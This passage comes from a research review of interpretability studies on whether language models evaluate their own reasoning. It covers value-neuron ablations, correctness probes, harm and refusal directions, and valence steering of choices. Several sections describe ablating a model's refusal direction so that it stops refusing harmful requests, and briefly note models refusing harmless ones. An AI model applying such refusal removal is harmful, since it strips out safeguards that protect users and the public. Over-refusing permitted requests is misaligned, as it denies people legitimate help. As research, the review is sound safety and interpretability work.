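The early forecasts were also only modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two tests, compared with 0.62 for a forecast based only on the length of the question. In the smallest model, question length did better on both tests. The comparison also favored the value probe, because its scores came from whichever pruning level worked best. At the end of a response, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

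Before the model starts writing, the probe can use only the question, so its forecast may just measure how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found this problem early in a model's reasoning. Hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the analysis controlled for difficulty, but they still distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. Comparing answers to the same question would also be a better test of the value probe.

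### Zeroing the value neurons

The 7B model normally solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. For comparison, they also zeroed 1% of the coordinates chosen in four other ways. The table shows the percentage of problems the model still solved.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Large weights | Wanda |
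|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average change | −54.9 | −0.6 | +1.2 | −3.6 | −9.4 |

Chance could easily change a score on 500 problems by one or two points, so neither the random coordinates nor those from the next-token probe had a clear effect. Wanda, a method for shrinking networks, ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of the activations they act on.

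The next-token probe, which had the same design and pruning as the value probe, controls for the use of a probe to select coordinates. Its coordinates overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, about what chance would produce. The control shows that a coordinate can matter to a probe without mattering to the model. But the result is puzzling, because a language model can't write anything without predicting the next token. Either these early layers don't yet contain much of that prediction, or a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

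Xu and colleagues also zeroed the value neurons in layer 2 on other tests.

| Test | Type | Intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

They suggest that the value neurons may therefore be specifically related to reward, though they describe all their ablations as preliminary evidence.

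### What the lost accuracy could mean

If the value neurons signal that a solution is going wrong, a model without them might continue with a bad approach and fail more often. But accuracy would also fall if these neurons helped the model keep track of the numbers in a problem, so a drop in accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations.

The contrast with factual recall suggests that reasoning depends on these coordinates more than recall does. It doesn't settle whether they represent a general estimate of success, because factual answers can also be right or wrong, so such an estimate should exist for both kinds of question.

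Length could explain some of the contrast. A solution to a mathematics problem takes many steps, while a factual answer may take only a few words. If the ablation gave every step a 3.5% chance of going wrong, a 20-step solution would avoid these errors about 49% of the time. Accuracy on MATH500 fell to about that fraction of its original value, from 75.2% to 37.0%. A one-step factual answer would avoid them 96.5% of the time, so accuracy on PopQA would fall by only about 1.5 points. An ablation that slightly disrupts all of the model's writing could therefore look like one that causes a large and specific loss of reasoning.

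Layer 2 was also where zeroing the value neurons did the least damage. Zeroing them in layer 5 cut accuracy on MATH500 to 1.2%, about what one would expect from a model that could no longer write coherent text. Testing factual recall after the layer 5 ablation would show whether such severe damage is still specific.

### Coordinates with unusually large activations

Xu and colleagues name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of solutions might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates might overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

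The overlap could matter a lot. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in many transformers, a few coordinates reach values far above the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. These values are called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero made some models much worse at predicting text but barely affected others, and it found no clear indicator of which models would get worse.

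Coordinates like these might also predict success without evaluating anything. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even the length of the residual stream's vector differs between correct and incorrect answers. A very large coordinate makes up much of that length, so it could help a probe predict correctness for this reason alone.

Xu and colleagues tested the overlap in layer 2. Zeroing massive activations raised accuracy on MATH500 by 0.8 points. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few coordinates that dominate comparisons between vectors, lowered it by 9.4 points, about a quarter of the loss from zeroing the value neurons. These results suggest that large activations are not the main explanation for that loss. However, massive activations may not have formed by layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they emerge at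 one layer and persist through later ones.

Ablating the coordinates selected by the Wanda control lowered mathematics scores by 0.4, 27.0, 8.2 and 1.8 points in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Wanda doesn't use success to select coordinates, so the layer 3 result shows that coordinates can matter a great deal to mathematics without being selected as evaluators. One possible explanation is that massive activations form in layer 3. A ranking based on each layer's own weights could detect them where they form but miss them in later layers, where the residual stream only carries them forward. The value probe reads the stream's running total, so it could still select them in layer 5. This explanation is speculative and wouldn't account for the 38.2-point loss from the value probe's coordinates in layer 2, but repeating the massive-activation control in layers 3 to 5 would test it.

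Mean ablation would be another simple test. In Qwen3-4B, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the vector containing a massive activation stays almost the same across inputs once the activation has formed. Mean ablation would barely change such a vector, as with the chess component whose output was always close to 100, but it would remove a forecast of success, which has to differ between problems. If mean ablation of the value neurons did little harm, most of the harm from zero ablation probably came from removing a constant.

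The average should come from the same kind of token, because massive activations in some models occur only at certain positions. In Qwen 2.5 they occur at every token, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). Random coordinates are a poor control for massive activations, because zeroing ordinary coordinates usually makes a much smaller change.

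### Ablating value neurons and tracking a dopamine neuron

Xu and colleagues measured one thing other than accuracy. They trained another probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. To estimate this chance, they had the model finish the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 of 10 attempts starting just before a paragraph succeed, and 8 of 10 starting just after it do, the change is +0.5. They kept only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3 in either direction, then pruned the probe as before.

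The researchers call the remaining coordinates dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. In their examples, coordinate 1517 in layer 5 rises sharply when the model finds a key step and drops when it makes a mistake. The overall relation is weaker than these examples suggest, since the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in the 7B model averaged 0.28 across layers.

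The predictions still helped a search program choose among four possible paragraphs at each step. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 when the program used the predictions, compared with 66.1% when it chose at random. Because the program used the signal to make the choice, as a chess engine's search uses a value head, the experiment doesn't show that the language models use the signal when they write on their own.

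To test whether the two sets of coordinates are connected, Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons in earlier layers of the 14B model and tracked the activation of coordinate 1517. Its peaks and troughs moved, and it no longer followed the changes in expected success. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates had little effect on this activation.

This is the closest they came to measuring evaluation under ablation, but the test is much less specific than the accuracy experiments. They zeroed 20% of the coordinates instead of 1%, and reported the effect on only one dopamine neuron. Zeroing that many could disturb many later coordinates, including ones unrelated to success, so the experiment needs to measure some of those for comparison. The ablation may also have changed coordinate 1517 in layer 5 directly, because it contains whatever earlier layers added to coordinate 1517. If coordinate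 1517 was among those they zeroed, its value would have changed without any evaluation being disrupted.

### What correctness signals represent

A probe that predicts correct answers may be detecting the model's own judgement of them, because the two usually agree. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the model's judgement was wrong. When the model was confidently mistaken, directions built from correct and incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The direction for the model's own judgement also worked across subject areas in all four models tested, while the direction for actual correctness did not.

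This isn't necessarily a problem for ablation, since an evaluation can be mistaken and still guide behaviour. But if the model's original verdicts were often wrong, removing an evaluator might change many of them without making them less accurate overall. To measure the damage, an experimenter should therefore compare the ablated model's verdicts with the intact model's as well as with the truth.

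*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) similarly distinguishes what produces a model's verdict on a computer program from whether that verdict is right. It describes testing the former by copying part of the hidden state from a run on one program into a run on another. If that part controls the verdict, the verdict should change when the two programs originally received different verdicts and stay the same otherwise.

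### Whether models use their confidence

Steering experiments suggest that signals like these can affect behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash". For rewrites made after the model had discovered the rule, they subtracted its average activation before the text satisfied the rule from its average activation afterwards. They then added this direction to Qwen3-8B's activations as it considered partial solutions to mathematics problems.

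Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that a given partial solution would succeed. When Jiang and colleagues asked whether the solution would fail, the same steering made "yes" less likely, so it had not just biased the model towards answering "yes". It also made the model backtrack less often in its own solutions. The direction therefore influenced both the model's judgement of fixed text and its behaviour, as an evaluation that guides reasoning should. But a direction that makes the model more assertive could also have both effects.

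In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined to answer from 66.5% to 7.0%. The steering direction came from trials that differed in the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The direction might therefore contain a tendency to decline as well as an estimate of whether the answer is right.

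*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reached a more negative conclusion, that a model's internal signal of error is diagnostic rather than causal. A probe could detect the signal from the first step of the model's reasoning, but four kinds of intervention failed to correct the errors. One of them, copying activations from correct solutions into wrong ones, made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. The paper's conclusion seems too strong, because incoherent output shows only that the copying disrupted the model. A signal of error could also influence reasoning without containing the information needed to correct the error.

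### Judging a fixed answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating evaluation. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Because the answer was already fixed, an ablation during the second run could change the judgement but not the answer.

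The model's judgement reflected more than the probability of its answer. Among wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens was no better than chance at predicting whether the model would accept the answer (an AUC of 0.48). The confidence the model had stated earlier was a fairly good predictor (0.74), and a probe at the line break after the answer was better still. The line break comes before the instruction to answer yes or no, so the probe can't be detecting a response the model is already preparing.

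For the causal tests, Kumaran and colleagues measured d′, which shows how well the model distinguishes right from wrong answers, regardless of its general tendency to say yes. A value of zero means it can't distinguish them. Replacing the answer's token embeddings with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the normal activation at the line break in layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. Restoring the activation at the next token had no effect, although a probe could read the signal there too.

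Mean ablation gave different results. Ablating the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.062 in any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer lowered d′ severely in earlier layers. At layer 27, ablating that token alone left d′ at 0.82, while ablating both tokens reduced it to 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry overlapping information, so ablating the line break has little effect as long as the other token is intact. Kumaran and colleagues found the same general pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, which has the same architecture as the model in the value-neuron ablations.

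Restoring the line break might have brought back the answer's content rather than an evaluation of it, and later layers could then have judged the answer afresh. Asking the model to repeat the answer under the same intervention would test this. The experiment also does not show whether the signal guides the model as it writes answers, because activations were ablated only while the model was judging them.

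### Measuring evaluation and performance separately

Xu and colleagues propose steering the value neurons and measuring both the probe's predictions and the model's performance. An ablation experiment could also measure both, provided every version of the model evaluates the same text. If the ablated model evaluated its own solutions instead, those solutions would probably be worse, so a low prediction might be accurate.

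The experimenter could give the intact and ablated models the same correct and incorrect finished solutions and ask them to judge each one, with the question worded both ways. Whether a finished solution is correct doesn't depend on how well the model would have continued it. A probe in a later layer could provide a second measure of evaluation. It shouldn't read the ablated coordinates directly, because it would then fail whether or not the rest of the model used them. If the probe fails, retraining it on the ablated model would show whether the information is gone or has only changed form.

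The experimenter could measure performance by giving both models the same partial solutions, some containing a mistake, and asking only for the next line, so that small faults don't accumulate. Losing an evaluation should mainly affect whether the model detects the mistake and goes back, while losing the ability to write mathematics should also affect how it continues a correct solution.

Further questions would test whether the model can still read the solution and do the individual sums in it. The table shows the expected effect of removing different kinds of information.

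| What the ablated coordinates provide | Judging a solution | Reading and single sums | Writing the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation that reasoning doesn't use | Worse | Same | Same |
| An evaluation that guides reasoning | Worse | Same | Worse, mainly after mistakes |
| Reading or arithmetic | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Something needed only for writing | Same | Same | Worse |

At most, the value-neuron results rule out the possibility that the model makes an evaluation its reasoning doesn't use. They don't distinguish between the other three possibilities because they include only the model's performance.

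The control ablation should do as much general damage as the ablation of the value neurons. Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, matched two ablations by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Ablating their chosen neurons hurt grammar more, while the matched control hurt other abilities more. It would be persuasive if ablating value neurons hurt verdicts on fixed solutions more, while an equally damaging control did more harm to the next line the model writes. The experimenter should use mean ablation for both sets.

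If the verdicts survived the ablation, the experimenter would still need to ablate the value neurons in several layers and at several tokens at once, because those in one place might compensate for the loss of those in another. In Gemma, the line break and the last token of the answer seemed to compensate for each other in this way.

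## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Judging a request harmful is an evaluation and refusing it is an action, so refusal is a natural case for testing whether a model can do one without the other. An experimenter can easily measure both by giving a model a request to see whether it refuses, then asking it in a separate run whether the request could cause harm. The results don't always match, since models refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones.

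### Estimating a direction for each

Researchers estimate a direction by averaging a model's activations over each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harm direction, and doing the same with accepted and refused requests gives a refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a refusal direction could control whether chat models refuse.

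Because the two contrasts use almost the same prompts, an experimenter could find only one direction in a model that has two. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones, and its activations represent harm and refusal equally strongly along two perpendicular directions, H and R. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests then gives H + 0.9R, and contrasting refused with answered requests gives 0.9H + R. The cosine between these two estimates is 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

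Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, got around this by using the mismatched cases and comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds to end the user's turn. Activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests at the first token, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused likewise grouped with harmless requests at the first token and with refused ones at the second. Harm therefore seems to be clearest at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the harmfulness direction at the first token and the refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between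 the two directions was only about 0.1.

### Asking whether the request is harmful

Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. These refusals alone don't show whether the steering made the model judge the request harmful or triggered a refusal directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

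The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the judgement. The second is weaker, because models also use "No" to refuse. A reader raised this ambiguity in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by directly producing such words. If so, the direction pushes the model towards the answer it was already giving, and the test can't detect a change in judgement. In an example from their conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a question about a *harmful* request changed "Certainly" to "No". A push towards refusing probably didn't make the model judge the request safe. Wording the question both ways, as Jiang and colleagues did when they steered along a value direction, would help.

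Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, applied the same test to newer models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the Llama result failed a control that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length. In that control, the harm direction flipped no judgements and pushed the replies towards "safe", so the causal claim rests on the Qwen result.

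### What a low cosine leaves open

In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later token. The cosine was 0.98 when both directions came from the end of the request, and about 0.5 during the model's reasoning. The 0.98 is hard to interpret because the two contrasts overlap, as in the example above. The 0.16 is also ambiguous, because a model can carry the same information along different directions at different tokens.

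Cosines also depend on the layer. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harm and refusal directions diverge most in late layers.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a low cosine. At the last token before the reply, the activations of OLMo-3-7B vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have sizeable cosines. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.10 there between refusal and moral judgement, and took this as active separation because it is below 0.41, the threshold that only 5% of random pairs exceed. But if the random cosines follow a bell curve, about a third of random pairs would have a cosine at least as close to zero. The result is consistent with two unrelated directions and doesn't show that the model actively separates them.

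Even a cosine of exactly zero doesn't show that two directions have separate functions. Suppose a layer reads the amount of harm along H and writes twice that amount along R, which is orthogonal to H. Ablating H would then remove the signal along R. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found such interactions: ablating one of two orthogonal directions changed how strongly later layers represented the other. The paper proposes a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the representation of the other unchanged across the layers studied.

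Separate decoding has the same limitation. Probes could detect harm in one layer and refusal in a later one whether the model computed the refusal signal entirely from the harm signal or didn't use the harm signal at all. An intervention can distinguish these cases. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that harm was easiest to detect in layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine between the two was at most 0.10 in every layer. When the experimenters added the harm direction in layer 10, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. The harm direction therefore wasn't enough to cause a refusal by itself in that model, which neither the cosine nor the probes could have shown.

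### Harm features upstream of refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether harm signals influence refusal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Yeo and colleagues looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They classed the features that appeared in every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features, which probably represent topics such as violence or drugs.

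They then pushed the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. They also measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I am sorry". As a control, they did the same to a random set with a hundred times as many features.

| Model | Features changed | Fall in refusal-feature activity | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
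| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

Harm features therefore act upstream of refusal features in both models. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues changed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. This had little effect on refusal in Llama, which is consistent with harm features influencing refusal mainly through the refusal features. The effect was larger in Gemma, so harm features may also influence refusal more directly there.

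The random control is weaker than its size suggests, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, and rescaling an inactive feature changes nothing. Random features as active as the selected ones would be a better comparison. Yeo and colleagues also drew all their candidates from features that point in nearly the same direction as refusal, so they could have missed harm features that don't. And they didn't ask the altered models whether the requests were harmful. The experiment shows that one group of features drives another, but the evidence that the first group evaluates requests comes from the topics its features respond to.

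Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar order in a much larger sample of 18 model pairs. Each pair consisted of a model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse. They trained probes to detect harm from what each layer adds to the residual stream. To measure how much each layer raised the log odds of refusal words over compliant ones, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before and after the layer. They then compared this increase between harmful and harmless requests.

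Harm was easier to detect in the output of attention layers than in that of feed-forward layers in all 36 models, especially early in the network. Post-training didn't systematically improve detection, but it increased the feed-forward layers' contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of models. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of these layers' positive contribution before post-training and 64% after. The method may make the contribution look later than it is, because the unembedding matrix is designed to decode the final layer and may miss a refusal signal that early layers encode differently. But this can't easily explain the rise, because Weng and colleagues used the same method before and after post-training.

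In six reasoning models, probes could detect harm throughout the written reasoning, but the feed-forward layers contributed little to refusal until just before the answer began.

Neither result shows that the two signals are connected, so Weng and colleagues also changed the output of early attention layers, which shifted the refusal signal at the end of the network. Restoring the later feed-forward layers to their normal output removed much of this shift, substantially more than restoring later attention layers did. This is good evidence that attention affects refusal through the feed-forward layers, although an attention layer can carry information about many things besides harm.

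### Models differ in what their refusals read

If refusal depends on evaluation, it might use a broad moral assessment or only a narrow signal of harm. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of requests that differ mainly in purpose, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about handling them honestly. Patching activations from one request into the run on the other changes both the refusal signal and a signal of moral approval or disapproval. Reblitz-Richardson then patched only the part of the activations in a moral subspace, a set of up to 16 directions estimated by contrasting moral with neutral text. The table shows the fraction of the full patching effect that remained.

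| Model | Refusal | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 |

In Llama, refusal depended on the moral subspace about as much as moral judgement did. In OLMo's layer 16, adding more moral directions increased the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level produced by the harm direction alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusals depend on harm in OLMo and on broad moral content in Llama, and reaches no conclusion about Qwen. Refusals in GPT-OSS also seem to depend on harm, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

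The layer 16 figures overstate the contrast between OLMo and Llama. At layer 12 in both models, OLMo's refusal figure is only 0.10 below its judgement figure, though it is still half of Llama's refusal figure. The OLMo experiment had 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for one version of the gap included zero. In OLMo, the harm direction alone reproduced only 33% of the full effect on refusal, so most of the difference between a refused request and its twin is something other than harm or morality as measured here.

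The choice of layer can change the result in another way. Patching in harmless content lowered Llama's refusal signal in layers 8 to 14 but had almost no effect in layer 16, apparently because earlier layers had already determined that the model would refuse. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion paper, lists measuring after the decision as one way to get a plausible but wrong answer.

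### How close this comes to a double dissociation

The evidence is better for the first half of a double dissociation, an ablation that impairs refusal and spares the judgement, than for the second. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in three models and tested them on harmful requests and on 48 moral judgement questions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral judgements correct |
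|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, judgement changed by two or three questions, which was within the range of random ablations. In Llama, random ablations left accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. Ablating that direction at half strength lowered Llama's judgement by 8 points, while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. Researchers had estimated the direction from refusals, yet ablating it affected judgement before it affected refusing. This fits the finding that Llama's refusals depend on broad moral content.

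Even in OLMo and Qwen, the judgement that survived ablation was about right and wrong in short scenarios. A model could lose its ability to recognize a harmful request and still answer these questions, so it would be better to ask the model whether the requests used to test refusal are harmful.

Two other studies support a separation between judging a request and acting on it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found that a refusal direction estimated from ordinary harmful requests also contributes when models decline to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. These people aren't asking for anything harmful, so the direction seems to serve refusal in general, although the models may be mistaking the disclosures for harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a different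 action, writing the harmful response. The researchers set to zero at most 0.001% of a model's weights, chosen for their part in producing harmful text. The models became much worse at writing such text but could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. They also refused more harmless requests than before, so refusing and writing harmful text weren't fully separate.

Evidence is mostly missing for the other half of the double dissociation, in which an ablation would impair judgement but leave refusal intact. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated OLMo's moral-judgement direction, accuracy on moral questions went from 74% to 76%, so the ablation didn't impair the function it targeted. It did raise refusals from 62% to 74%, while random ablations left them unchanged. Steering along the harm direction changed Qwen's judgements, but steering doesn't test whether those judgements normally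 depend on that direction.

The table has the least evidence for refusal surviving damage to the judgement of harm. Yeo and colleagues found instead that disrupting harm features weakened refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) comes closest to supplying the missing evidence. In one model, much stronger recognition of harm did not increase refusals, but only when the components that produce refusal were missing. That suggests that harm recognition needs those components to cause a refusal, not that refusal is independent of harm recognition.

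If refusal depends on the judgement of harm, this cell should stay empty. The experiments so far fit this dependence better than two independent systems. To test it with ablation, an experimenter would need to damage the harm signal enough to make the model misjudge requests, then check whether its refusals followed the mistaken judgements.

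## Positive and negative internal states and the choices that follow

A judgement of harm applies to a request, but a model might also evaluate its own situation or options. Research on this question uses the idea of valence, which Choi and Weber (2026) define in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* as how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. Psychologists distinguish valence from arousal, the intensity of an emotion. For example, dread and weariness are both unpleasant, but dread is much more intense.

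Researchers often estimate a valence direction with the same method they use for a harm direction, but they contrast pleasant with unpleasant text. Models seem to organize emotions partly by valence. Choi and Weber had two models label the emotions in Reddit comments, then measured how easily a classifier could use the models' activations to distinguish each pair of emotions. The resulting map of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. But a model needs this information just to recognize the tone of a text.

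A valence direction could also be a feature of output style. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) gave three small models messages containing good or bad news, such as getting into a dream PhD programme or being rejected from it, and measured whether the next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" or one like "noted" or "sorry". Adding a good-news direction while the models processed neutral messages shifted their predictions towards the cheerful words. But "congratulations" is the polite reply to good news, so this direction may control how a model writes without representing any evaluation. A stronger test would measure the direction's effect on something other than tone, such as a choice.

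### Choosing between two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran such a test in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They started with short first-person passages, 224 depicting positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and 224 depicting negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They used the model's middle-layer activations on these passages to estimate a valence direction, then removed from it the ten directions along which activations on neutral passages varied most.

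In each session, the model encountered two labels with no meaning, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over twelve turns, six for each zone, a message told the model which zone it was in and asked for a few sentences about its experience there. Berg and Kaiser steered along the valence direction during the turns for one zone, which they picked at random, but not during the turns for the other. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. They measured the choice by

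m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

so a positive m means that the model favours the zone where it was steered.

The more positive the steering in a zone, the more the model favoured that zone. But steering also changed what the model wrote. In OLMo-2-32B, the model Berg and Kaiser studied most, positive steering produced a serene forest with birdsong, and negative steering produced flickering lights and air "thick with dread". These descriptions were still in the model's input when it chose. When Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same transcripts again without steering, its choices still followed the original dose. A direction that affected only writing style could therefore produce this result, because a gloomy description of one zone could lead the model to choose the other.

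### Holding the visible text fixed

Berg and Kaiser's second experiment ruled out this explanation. The model first wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. It then processed the finished transcript again, while Berg and Kaiser added the valence direction only at the tokens in one zone's turns. Steering was off when the model chose, and its input text was the same at every dose.

Steering can still affect the choice because transformers reuse vectors computed from earlier text. For each token, every attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, in the KV cache, and its heads use them when they process later tokens. (This "value" has nothing to do with how good something is.) Steering the model while it processes a description changes the vectors cached for those tokens, which the model uses when it chooses.

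The choice again varied with the strength of steering. In one session that Berg and Kaiser give in full, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with full positive steering. Considering only the two zones, the probability of choosing the steered one rose from about 86% to 97%, and the odds rose nearly sixfold. The average effect over 160 sessions with OLMo was about as large as the corresponding hidden effect in the first experiment, where the model had written its descriptions under steering.

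Holding the text fixed serves the same purpose as response controls in animal experiments, such as instructed eye movements. The model's own writing could confound the results, so the control keeps it identical in every condition.

The final answer needs its own control because steering might simply make a zone's name easier to produce. Berg and Kaiser asked some models which zone they would *avoid*, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown one. If steering had only made the name easier to produce, the models would have given it more often in answer to both questions.

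The models also had to repeat the first description of a zone word for word. Accuracy stayed broadly stable in five of the seven models but fell with stronger steering in Gemma and Mistral, so steering didn't seem to damage most models' memory of the text. It might still have changed how the models interpreted the text, for example by making a neutral description seem cheerful. Asking the models to rate each description's tone under the same steering would test this. But the effect doesn't depend on a description, since it remained when each turn contained only the zone's name and an empty reply.

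### Control directions and differences between models

Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects on OLMo's choices, and these effects were centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also built directions for three contrasts unrelated to valence, namely indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these directions affected choice less than valence did. Some made the model avoid the steered zone whichever way they pointed, which suggests a general preference against being steered rather than a preference for, say, large places.

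These are better controls than random directions because they carry a meaning the model can use. But they didn't always work as intended. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards "indoor" made the model less likely to describe its surroundings as indoor. None of the controls tested arousal. Three of the four positive states are calm, while distress, frustration and dread are tense, so the valence direction may partly represent calmness.

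The hidden effect was robust in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Gemma also responded strongly to random directions and tended to avoid whichever zone Berg and Kaiser had steered.

At full strength, the added steering vector was 30% as long as a typical activation on neutral text in OLMo and 70% as long in Mistral. Steering this strong might have effects that ordinary activations never have. But in the three models where Berg and Kaiser tried weaker steering, they could still detect the effect at one thirty-second of full strength.

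### When in training the effect appears

Berg and Kaiser looked for the effect in released versions of OLMo from several stages of training, giving each version the same transcripts and steering it with the same vector. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had learned only to predict text. It was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO).

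The valence direction itself hardly changed. Directions estimated separately at each stage had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.99. Berg and Kaiser conclude that preference training uses an existing representation of valence, perhaps because the model learns to associate positive representations with preferred outputs.

This fits the idea that training can connect an evaluation to action. But the effect of the *visible* descriptions changed in the same way across versions, and was also small in the base model. The base model might not have learned to answer a question about which zone it prefers, whatever information it had about the zones. Preference training could also make all of a model's choices more decisive, which would increase both effects. Measuring how strongly each version responds to unrelated reasons for choosing a zone, such as a promised reward, would help distinguish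 these explanations.

### Whose state affects the choice

The results so far might suggest that the model remembers being in a good or bad state and acts on that memory. To test this, Berg and Kaiser replaced the model's visits with visits by a person called Maya and steered the model while it processed the passages about her, after which the model made its own choice. The table shows the effect of steering during Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering during the model's own visits. The measure of effect combines choosing a zone with avoiding one.

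| Experiment | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
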